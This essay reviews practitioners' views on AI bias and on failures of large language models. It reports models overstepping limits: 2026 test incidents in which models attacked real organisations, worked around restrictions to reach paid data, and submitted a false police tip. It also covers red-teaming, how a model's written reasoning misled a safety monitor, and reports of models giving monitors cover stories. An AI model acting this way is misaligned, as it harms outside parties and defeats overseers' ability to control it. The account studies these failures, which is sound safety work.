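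A team working on the model that screens job applicants might notice that it gives low scores to people with career breaks. The team decides that this is a fairness problem, since more women than men may have taken time off to raise children, and plans to compare the scores of men and women before each release. But this requires data on applicants' sex, which some may not want to give, so fairness conflicts with privacy. The team could ask applicants to volunteer the information and store it separately from their résumés.

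A team can fail at any of these steps. If it had an 80% chance of getting each one right, independently of the others, it would complete all four only 41% of the time (0.8⁴). General training about why ethics matters mainly helps with the first step. According to Prégent and Grinbaum, a 2026 survey by Evans and Maris found that practitioners had particular difficulty turning ethical requirements into design measures. In early trials of Prégent and Grinbaum's course, participants also struggled with the second step, matching the problems they had found with the right requirement.

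Even skilled practitioners who are aware of a problem may lack the time or money to fix it. One engineer whom Widder and Nafus interviewed had no time set aside in a normal week to think about responsible AI, and nobody senior had asked for it. In a study by Madaio and colleagues that Pant and colleagues reviewed, a practitioner said there was no budget for the extra data needed for more fairness tests. Another had to release a product in many languages at once and described the pressure as "the gas pedal is to the metal".

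In Olson's survey of software practitioners, 25% of those from marginalised groups did not feel empowered to act when an ethical issue arose. Others may fear losing business. An engineer told Widder and Nafus that the company was already losing customers and that raising ethics with each one could create "a bottleneck".

Practitioners can also be too confident in their own good intentions. An engineer in Christodoulou and Iordanou's study said that most people in the field think of themselves as good, assume that only bad people do harm, and so never question the algorithms they write. Another, who worked on photo recognition and described himself as "an old white guy", said he recognised only white men with beards, and the same thing happened in his software. He said his team knew about the bias and had "framed out the ethics". He could explain where the bias came from, but this had not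 led the team to correct it.

### Nine practitioners on where bias comes from

Malone-Gawu interviewed nine people who design, develop or govern AI systems, and compared their accounts with public reports, policy papers and published cases. She traced bias to history, design assumptions and pressure for speed.

Some of these sources of bias are harder to deal with than others. Developers can't change the history behind a set of medical records. If poorer patients saw doctors less often, their records will contain fewer diagnoses, and a model may rate them as healthier. But a hospital can choose another measure of need or examine a sample of patients to find out what the records missed. Design assumptions are easier to change once somebody notices them, though confirmation bias may lead developers to prefer a model that agrees with what they already believe. Pressure for speed is a management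 decision, and a company could reduce it by, for example, allowing four weeks for testing instead of two.

The participants still wanted to address bias. They said that technical corrections alone could not make a system fair, and called for more diverse teams, clearer accountability and attention to ethics from the start of a project. Many saw regulation as a safeguard, because without it they had to defend fairness work to colleagues who cared about deadlines and budgets. Several thought common standards like those in the European Union's AI Act would give the field the consistency it lacked. Some said a team's intention to design responsibly weakened as the project went on.

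Malone-Gawu's conclusions closely match her starting point. Her dissertation's stated purpose was to address the problem that AI systems reproduce inequities through biased data, cognitive shortcuts and institutions that favour efficiency. She also chose intersectionality for the analysis, a theory that focuses on how race, gender, class and other forms of disadvantage combine. A researcher who looks for these causes is likely to find them and may pay less attention to others, such as coding errors or samples that are too small. The causes may well be real, since they fit many earlier cases, but nine interviews cannot show how much of the bias in AI each one explains.

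### Differences by role, country and sector

The surveys can show which groups know more about ethical principles, although knowing more does not make people more or less likely to think problems are inevitable. In *Understanding Ethical Practices in AI*, product managers, requirements analysts and researchers reported knowing most principles better than testers and security staff did. Women and people who worked for governments or mid-sized companies also reported greater familiarity. Testers were among the least familiar, which is a little worrying because they may be the last people to examine a product before its release. But the survey relied on self-reports, and someone who writes ethics policies may recognise more principles by name without being any better at spotting unfairness.

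European participants reported being less familiar with most principles and government initiatives than North American participants did. The exceptions were data protection, the right to privacy and the AI Act, which are all part of European law. This suggests that people learn the principles they have to follow. It might also mean that North Americans are more willing to call themselves familiar with something. Neither explanation applies to the earlier Finnish survey, which found almost no difference between Finnish and American companies.

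The experts Addis and Kutar interviewed thought that organisations in regulated sectors were further ahead on data protection, and that large technology and financial companies were more likely to bring specialists together to discuss the risks of AI. They said start-ups had fewer data scientists, took more risks and might not know which questions to ask about bias. The experts were describing other people's companies, so they may have relied on reputation as well as experience.

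The problems that practitioners expect also depend on what their systems do. In *AI Ethics Principles in Practice* (2021), Sanderson, Douglas and colleagues interviewed 21 scientists and engineers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, which works on health, farming, biosecurity and the environment. They sent each participant a summary of the Australian government's eight AI principles before the interview, then asked which three or four mattered most in their work. Reliability and safety came up in 19 interviews, privacy in 17 and fairness in only 10, even though it was on the list.

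People whose model identifies crop pests have less reason to think about discrimination than people whose model screens job applicants, but they may still overlook cases where it matters. If most of the training photographs come from large farms in one region, the model could work badly for small farmers elsewhere. The CSIRO participants often described such gaps between training data and real use as reliability problems. One warned that a model with little training data can give "some really weird results" in unusual cases. A practitioner at a company that makes hiring software might call the same fault bias, so a survey with questions only about bias will miss some people who worry about it but call it something else.

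Another CSIRO participant described a problem that really is unavoidable, the conflict between privacy and usefulness, which the team was "always dealing with". The example was differential privacy, a method that adds random noise to results so that nobody can reliably tell whether a particular person's record is in the data. More noise protects people better but makes the results less accurate, though the loss of accuracy matters less when there is more data. If a hospital adds noise that changes a count by 10 on average, a count of 20,000 patients will be off by about 0.05%, but a count of 40 patients with a rare disease will be off by about 25%.

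## 2022 to December 2026: makers of large language models on failures they cannot rule out

A hospital that adds noise to its patient counts can calculate in advance how far off the counts will be, but nobody can do this for a large language model. These programs learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, and can then answer questions, write software or carry out tasks online. They reached the general public in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Their makers now publish long accounts of failures they did not foresee.

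A model that screens job applicants has one task, so its developers can at least list the ways it might go wrong. A general-purpose model may translate a recipe for one person and advise the next on a lease. Its makers wrote no rules for either task. The model's behaviour comes from its training, so they usually can't fix a fault by correcting a line of code. They have to change the training, the instructions or the filters around the model, then test it again in case the fix changed something else.

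Most companies that build products on a large language model had no part in training it. They send instructions (prompts) to another company's model and rarely know what text it was trained on. Their position is much like that of the translation engineer whom Widder and Nafus interviewed, who relied on a framework that other people had written. This makes it easy to believe that a failure was unavoidable, even if it was not.

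### Interviews with people who build on language models or attack them

For *Building Your Own Product Copilot* (2023), Parnin, Soares and colleagues interviewed 26 professional software engineers who were adding assistants based on language models to their companies' products. The engineers found workable prompts largely by trial and error. Ordinary software tests helped little, because the same input could produce a good answer one time and a bad one the next. One engineer ran each test ten times and passed it if seven of the answers were good.

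An assistant that answers a certain question well 80% of the time has about an 88% chance of passing that test. Users, who normally ask only once, will get a bad answer one time in five. Even an assistant that is right half the time would pass about one test in six. This threshold may be fine for suggested email subjects, which users can ignore, but not for drug doses. In either case the team has chosen how much error to accept, so it can't later describe all of that error as a property of the technology.

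Teams also find it hard to say in advance what a bad answer is. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues watched nine practitioners use a tool that helps people write automatic checks for a model's output. The participants needed criteria to grade the answers, but they changed those criteria as they graded, which the researchers called "criteria drift". A team therefore can't write a complete list of failures before it has seen any output. But the finding also weakens the excuse that nobody could have known, because reading a few hundred answers before release takes little effort and will show a team problems it had not thought of.

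*Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023) is based on interviews with more than two dozen people who do "red teaming", which means attacking a model to find its limits. Participants described a manual craft, which they did out of curiosity and enjoyment as well as concern about harm. The researchers sorted their methods into 12 strategies and 35 techniques. They also wrote of an "alchemist mindset", because the attackers often knew that a trick worked without knowing why. Someone who works this way can prove that a model fails but cannot estimate how many failures remain.

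None of these studies counted how many participants thought failure was unavoidable, and the models they used were far weaker than those of late 2026. Researchers have, however, tried to prove whether one common failure is unavoidable.

### Are false statements unavoidable?

Language models sometimes state falsehoods fluently and with confidence, which people in the field call "hallucination". Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) argued in *Hallucination is Inevitable* that no model can be free of it. They treat a model as a program that gives an answer to every question, and say it hallucinates whenever its answer differs from the correct one. Their main proof uses an old technique from mathematics called diagonalisation:

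1. Put all the models of a given type in a numbered list, including those nobody has built yet. This is possible because each is a finite program.
2. Number all possible questions too.
3. Define the correct answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's answer. For question 2, choose something other than the answers of models 1 and 2, and so on.

With three models and three questions, the result might look like this:

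| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Question 1** | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| **Question 2** | 9 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| **Question 3** | 6 | 6 | 1 | 8 |

Model 1 is wrong from the first question onwards, model 2 from the second and model 3 from the third. If the list goes on forever, every model on it is wrong about infinitely many questions. More training does not help, because the improved model is also on the list.

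The proof is sound, but it establishes less than the title suggests. The mathematicians chose its "correct answers" to defeat the models, and nobody asks a chatbot about them, so the proof does not establish how often a model will be wrong about leases or recipes. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) made this objection precise in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*. A model can be wrong about infinitely many questions and still be wrong very rarely. For example, if it fails only on questions 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, it makes six mistakes in the first million.

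When a model answers "I don't know", Xu's definition also counts that as a hallucination because it differs from the correct answer, even though it misleads no one.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at OpenAI, accept that some errors follow from the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate text, but argue that the finished model does not have to state these errors as facts. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, but birthdays do not. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, the model can be expected to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong after this stage. But a program that contained a fixed list of questions and answers, and said "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. Although such a program would not be very useful, it refutes the claim that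 all models must hallucinate.

They ask why real models guess so much, and their answer is that developers reward guessing. Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for declining. A student who faces such an exam should never leave a blank. The incentive changes if wrong answers cost points:

| | No penalty for a wrong answer | A wrong answer costs 3 points |
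|---|---|---|
| **Guess with a 20% chance of being right** | 0.2 | 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 3 = −2.2 |
| **Guess with an 80% chance of being right** | 0.8 | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 |
| **Decline to answer** | 0 | 0 |

If a wrong answer carries a penalty of 3 points, guessing raises a model's expected score only if the model is more than 75% likely to be right. Kalai and colleagues want test makers to state such a threshold in the question, so that a model can adjust to it. They think the main tests on which companies compete should do this, because a separate test for hallucination cannot outweigh many others that reward guessing.

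OpenAI illustrated the argument with two of its own models from 2025. On a test of short factual questions, the older o4-mini answered 24% correctly, got 75% wrong and declined 1%. A small version of GPT-5 answered 22% correctly, got 26% wrong and declined 52%. A ranking by correct answers alone would put o4-mini first, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers.

In the fall of 2026, leading models still differed widely in how often they guessed on questions they did not answer correctly. In tests by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, the rates ranged from 4% to 59%. If two models each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly, the one with the 59% rate will make about 24 false statements, and the one with the 4% rate will make one or two. The rate must depend partly on how companies design and train their models, so a company can't explain a high rate by citing a theorem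 that applies equally to its competitors.

The rate does not measure a model's knowledge, and lowering it can mean withholding useful guesses. Someone who asks for the name of a half-remembered film may be glad of a guess that is right one time in five. Declining to answer also prevents errors only when the model assigns low confidence to the answers it would get wrong. If 2% of the answers it rates as near certain are wrong, it will still give those answers, however heavily errors are penalized. So anyone who wants a useful model probably has to accept some false statements, but the makers have a great deal of control over how many.

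### Two explanations of the same laboratory incidents

By 2026 models could take actions as well as answer questions, so their failures could do more damage than a false birthday. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the systems of the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, then searched its own records. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 test runs, a Claude model had broken into the real systems of outside organisations. Three organisations were affected.

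In tests that were supposed to be harmless, Anthropic gave models a fictional scenario in which they had to break into a simulated machine and find a hidden piece of data. The company switched off some safeguards to learn what the models could do. The instructions said there was no internet access, but there was, because Anthropic and the outside firm that built the tests had misunderstood each other and neither noticed. While working on the exercise, the models attacked real targets.

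Anthropic first explained this, on July 30, as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The "harness" is the software around the model, and "alignment" here means how far the model acts as its makers intend. On this account, people had set up the test wrongly and the models had, "arguably reasonably", mistaken the real internet for part of the simulation.

Six weeks later Anthropic revised this in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which added a fourth incident, from January 2026. The company still blamed the misconfiguration, but now also faulted the models for pursuing the task recklessly and for "biased reasoning", meaning that they read evidence in whatever way justified continuing. It wrote that in July it had been too confident about Claude's beliefs, when its only evidence was Claude's own account of them.

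The change rests mainly on experiments. Researchers restarted the recorded runs from chosen points and edited the evidence the model was given. With Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious case, stronger hints that the surroundings were real made little difference to its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also gave individual pieces of evidence to separate copies of Mythos 5 without the history of the run. These copies were much more likely to treat the evidence as a sign that the system was real.

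The other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it attacked much less often. An internal research model had stopped of its own accord when it realised that its target was real, and in July Anthropic took this as a hopeful sign. But the model carried on in most reruns, so the good outcome may have been luck.

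The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* blamed the test: "The environment lied to the model by accident, and the model believed it." That fits the start of each run but does not explain why Mythos 5 kept going as the evidence mounted, or why copies of the same model read that evidence correctly. Still, terms such as "belief" are hard to apply to a program, and Anthropic says its own researchers sometimes disagreed about what the evidence meant.

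A separate case shows that the behaviour did not depend on the misconfiguration. The UK's AI Security Institute had tested Mythos 5 with internet access deliberately switched on, as was its normal practice then. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in nine of 43 runs the model took actions that went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people and organisations. If that rate is typical of such conditions, ten runs would have about a 90% chance of revealing the problem, so a safe imitation of those conditions could have exposed it. Anthropic had not tried one, and its tests before release had never combined mixed signals about whether the surroundings were real with a task that had no permitted solution.

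### How far the incidents were normal accidents

Some features resemble Perrow's normal accidents, in which small failures combine in a way nobody planned. The attacks could reach real targets only because the test machines were online, and that connection would have mattered much less if the models had stopped at the first signs that a target was real.

Developers had relied on a model's written reasoning to show them what it was doing, but that reasoning can mislead a safeguard, much as the indicator light at Three Mile Island misled the plant's operators. After the Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic checked whether an automated monitor that it uses elsewhere would have caught it. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because it also read the model's reasoning, which described the surroundings as simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning and left the actions and their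 results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

Other features do not fit Perrow's theory, which requires tight coupling. These runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours, which left plenty of time for anyone watching to step in. The four incidents also came from tests built by the same outside firm and shared one fault, the open connection, which went unnoticed from January to July. That looks more like an ordinary broken component than an unusual combination of failures. Somebody could have found the fault by trying to open a public website from a test machine.

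Anthropic says much the same. In July it listed checks that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely, including testing every route to the internet, watching the runs live and reading the records more thoroughly. It also thought the models would probably not have gone online at all if the prompt had said which systems were off limits. In September it wrote that the incidents would not have occurred if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as planned.

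Anthropic also had some warning of the models' part in the events, since it had described milder forms of both faults in the reports it publishes with new models. It had prepared training exercises in which the task is impossible and the model is rewarded for accepting failure. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with these exercises and one without. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but within the usual variation, and employees found it much more usable. Anthropic released that version and now calls dropping the exercises "a mistake stemming from imperfect information".

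Later experiments support that judgement. On a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, the released Mythos 5 averaged about 4.1 for biased reasoning. A version that researchers trained from the same midpoint with a wider set of such exercises averaged about 2.8. The comparison doesn't show what the few early exercises would have achieved, and Anthropic had some weak evidence at the time that they made the model lazy. But the company was weighing caution against convenience, so this was a decision rather than an accident, though a reasonable one given what people there knew.

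Anthropic has not found the root cause of the biased reasoning. One possible cause is that much of the training takes place in simulated environments. A model that concludes during training that it is in a simulation is usually right, so it may lean towards that conclusion when it is unsure. This resembles the emergent bias that Friedman and Nissenbaum described.

It is less clear whether the next failure can be prevented. In 150 runs of a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action 82% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so 31% and 33% of the time. These figures do not predict how often the models would do harm in ordinary use, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour and the newer models acted harmfully only after concluding, correctly, that the situation was simulated. They do suggest that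 better training reduced the fault but did not remove it.

Anthropic holds that any single layer of protection will sometimes fail, and that no one yet knows how to find every failure before release. The evidence supports this as a general forecast, but that forecast would be a poor defence of these incidents, and the company does not use it as one. In July it wrote that it was approaching the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone". This is in keeping with the engineering custom of the blameless review, which looks for causes without punishing anyone so that people will speak freely.

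Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes changes including monitors that halt a run when a model unexpectedly reaches the internet, and stricter rules for outside firms. The changes also raise the standard for other laboratories, which will find it hard to say that nobody could have known if they now run such tests without checking the internet connection. Anthropic has also given METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, wide access to its records and staff. This access matters because most of what outsiders know about the incidents comes from Anthropic itself.

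### Failures during ordinary tasks

A month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described cases in which nobody had told a model to attack anything. It lists four kinds of behaviour, including submitting a sensitive form on a real website and working around a restriction to reach data that required a fee. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. The company judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than the earlier incidents.

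In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, had to make up and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On July 18 it reached a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and sent the police an invented sighting through their tip form. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026), the model's instructions forbade it to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but they "did not rule out form submissions". The police treated the tip as spam, but they called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable" and, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), said that such cases "involve real victims, grieving families".

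A program that acts on thousands of random pages will sooner or later reach a form with real consequences, even though nobody could have predicted that page or that message. The developers had written a list of forbidden actions, so the model could do anything they forgot to mention. A list of permitted actions would have been safer because anything they forgot would have been blocked. If the model had been allowed only to read and click links, it could not have sent the tip, though the developers would also have learned less about how it handles forms.

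Anthropic thinks clearer instructions might have avoided some of these failures, according to a summary on the Korean developers' forum PyTorchKR (2026). It adds that people give models vague tasks every day, so careful wording cannot be the only protection. Most of the cases involved what the company calls persistence, where a model that can't finish a task as instructed works around the restriction instead of stopping. Developers can rewrite the instructions for a test but not the requests of millions of customers, so the model has to stop itself at the right moment or a safeguard around it has to stop it. By the time it published the report, Anthropic had turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

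### What laboratory staff are reported to believe

Some people inside the laboratories doubt that these precautions will be enough. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published on November 24, that many employees of the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. The article relies on more than two dozen unnamed sources, who said that models had become difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests and that researchers had found no technical solution for the most advanced ones. Some insiders think the problem is fixable. Others are not convinced and say that companies should stop training new models.

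The article is good evidence that these doubts exist and that staff are arguing about them, but it is press reporting rather than a survey and cannot show how common they are. Twenty-five people would be 0.5% of a workforce of 5,000, and some of the sources for the debate about training did not work at either company. "Many employees" is therefore the sources' impression of what their colleagues think. Alarmed people also have more reason than others to talk to a journalist.

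A few people have spoken under their own names. In September the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and wrote that the people building AI sincerely think it could kill everyone before the end of the decade. He added that many executives and senior researchers soften their wording for the press. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, replied that "Jacob is correct". Fortune (2026) quoted another researcher, Marks, as saying that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Marks said that researchers can so far only "nudge AIs towards better behavior" and cannot align them reliably.

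These worries predate the current models. In March, *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) described a report commissioned by the American government that had found significant concern among workers at leading AI companies. Unlike in 2024, staff can now point to real incidents.

The unnamed sources told Mills that the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or give a "cover story" to satisfy the people monitoring them, and the public record supports some of this. Anthropic's September assessment shows that a model's written reasoning can mislead a monitor. But the company found no attempt to conceal evidence in those incidents, so the assessment doesn't confirm the stronger claim about deception, which concerns models that outsiders cannot examine.

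The "fixable" and "stop training" positions may be closer than they sound. A researcher who thinks present methods cannot control the strongest models could hope for better methods and still want to stop training until they exist. The disagreement would then be about timing. A researcher who thinks no method will ever work has a different reason to stop, the same one Perrow gave for abandoning nuclear power. The article does not report how many of its sources hold either view.

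Marks said companies also keep building because of commercial pressure and the fear of "less responsible" competitors. On this view, the danger persists because no company gains by stopping alone, and an agreement that covered all of them could change that. Anthropic's September assessment supports "a coordinated, verifiable approach" to slowing the most advanced development, partly to give safety research time to catch up. Several of Mills's sources, however, feared that executives would put profit before safety.

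OpenAI responded to the report by saying it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic responded that it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us", and had already delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow more security work. Some staff have proposed keeping future models inside the companies and offering outsiders only selected products built on them. Anthropic's spokesperson warned that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The company's own reports support this, because every incident they describe happened in testing or internal use, before any customer was involved.
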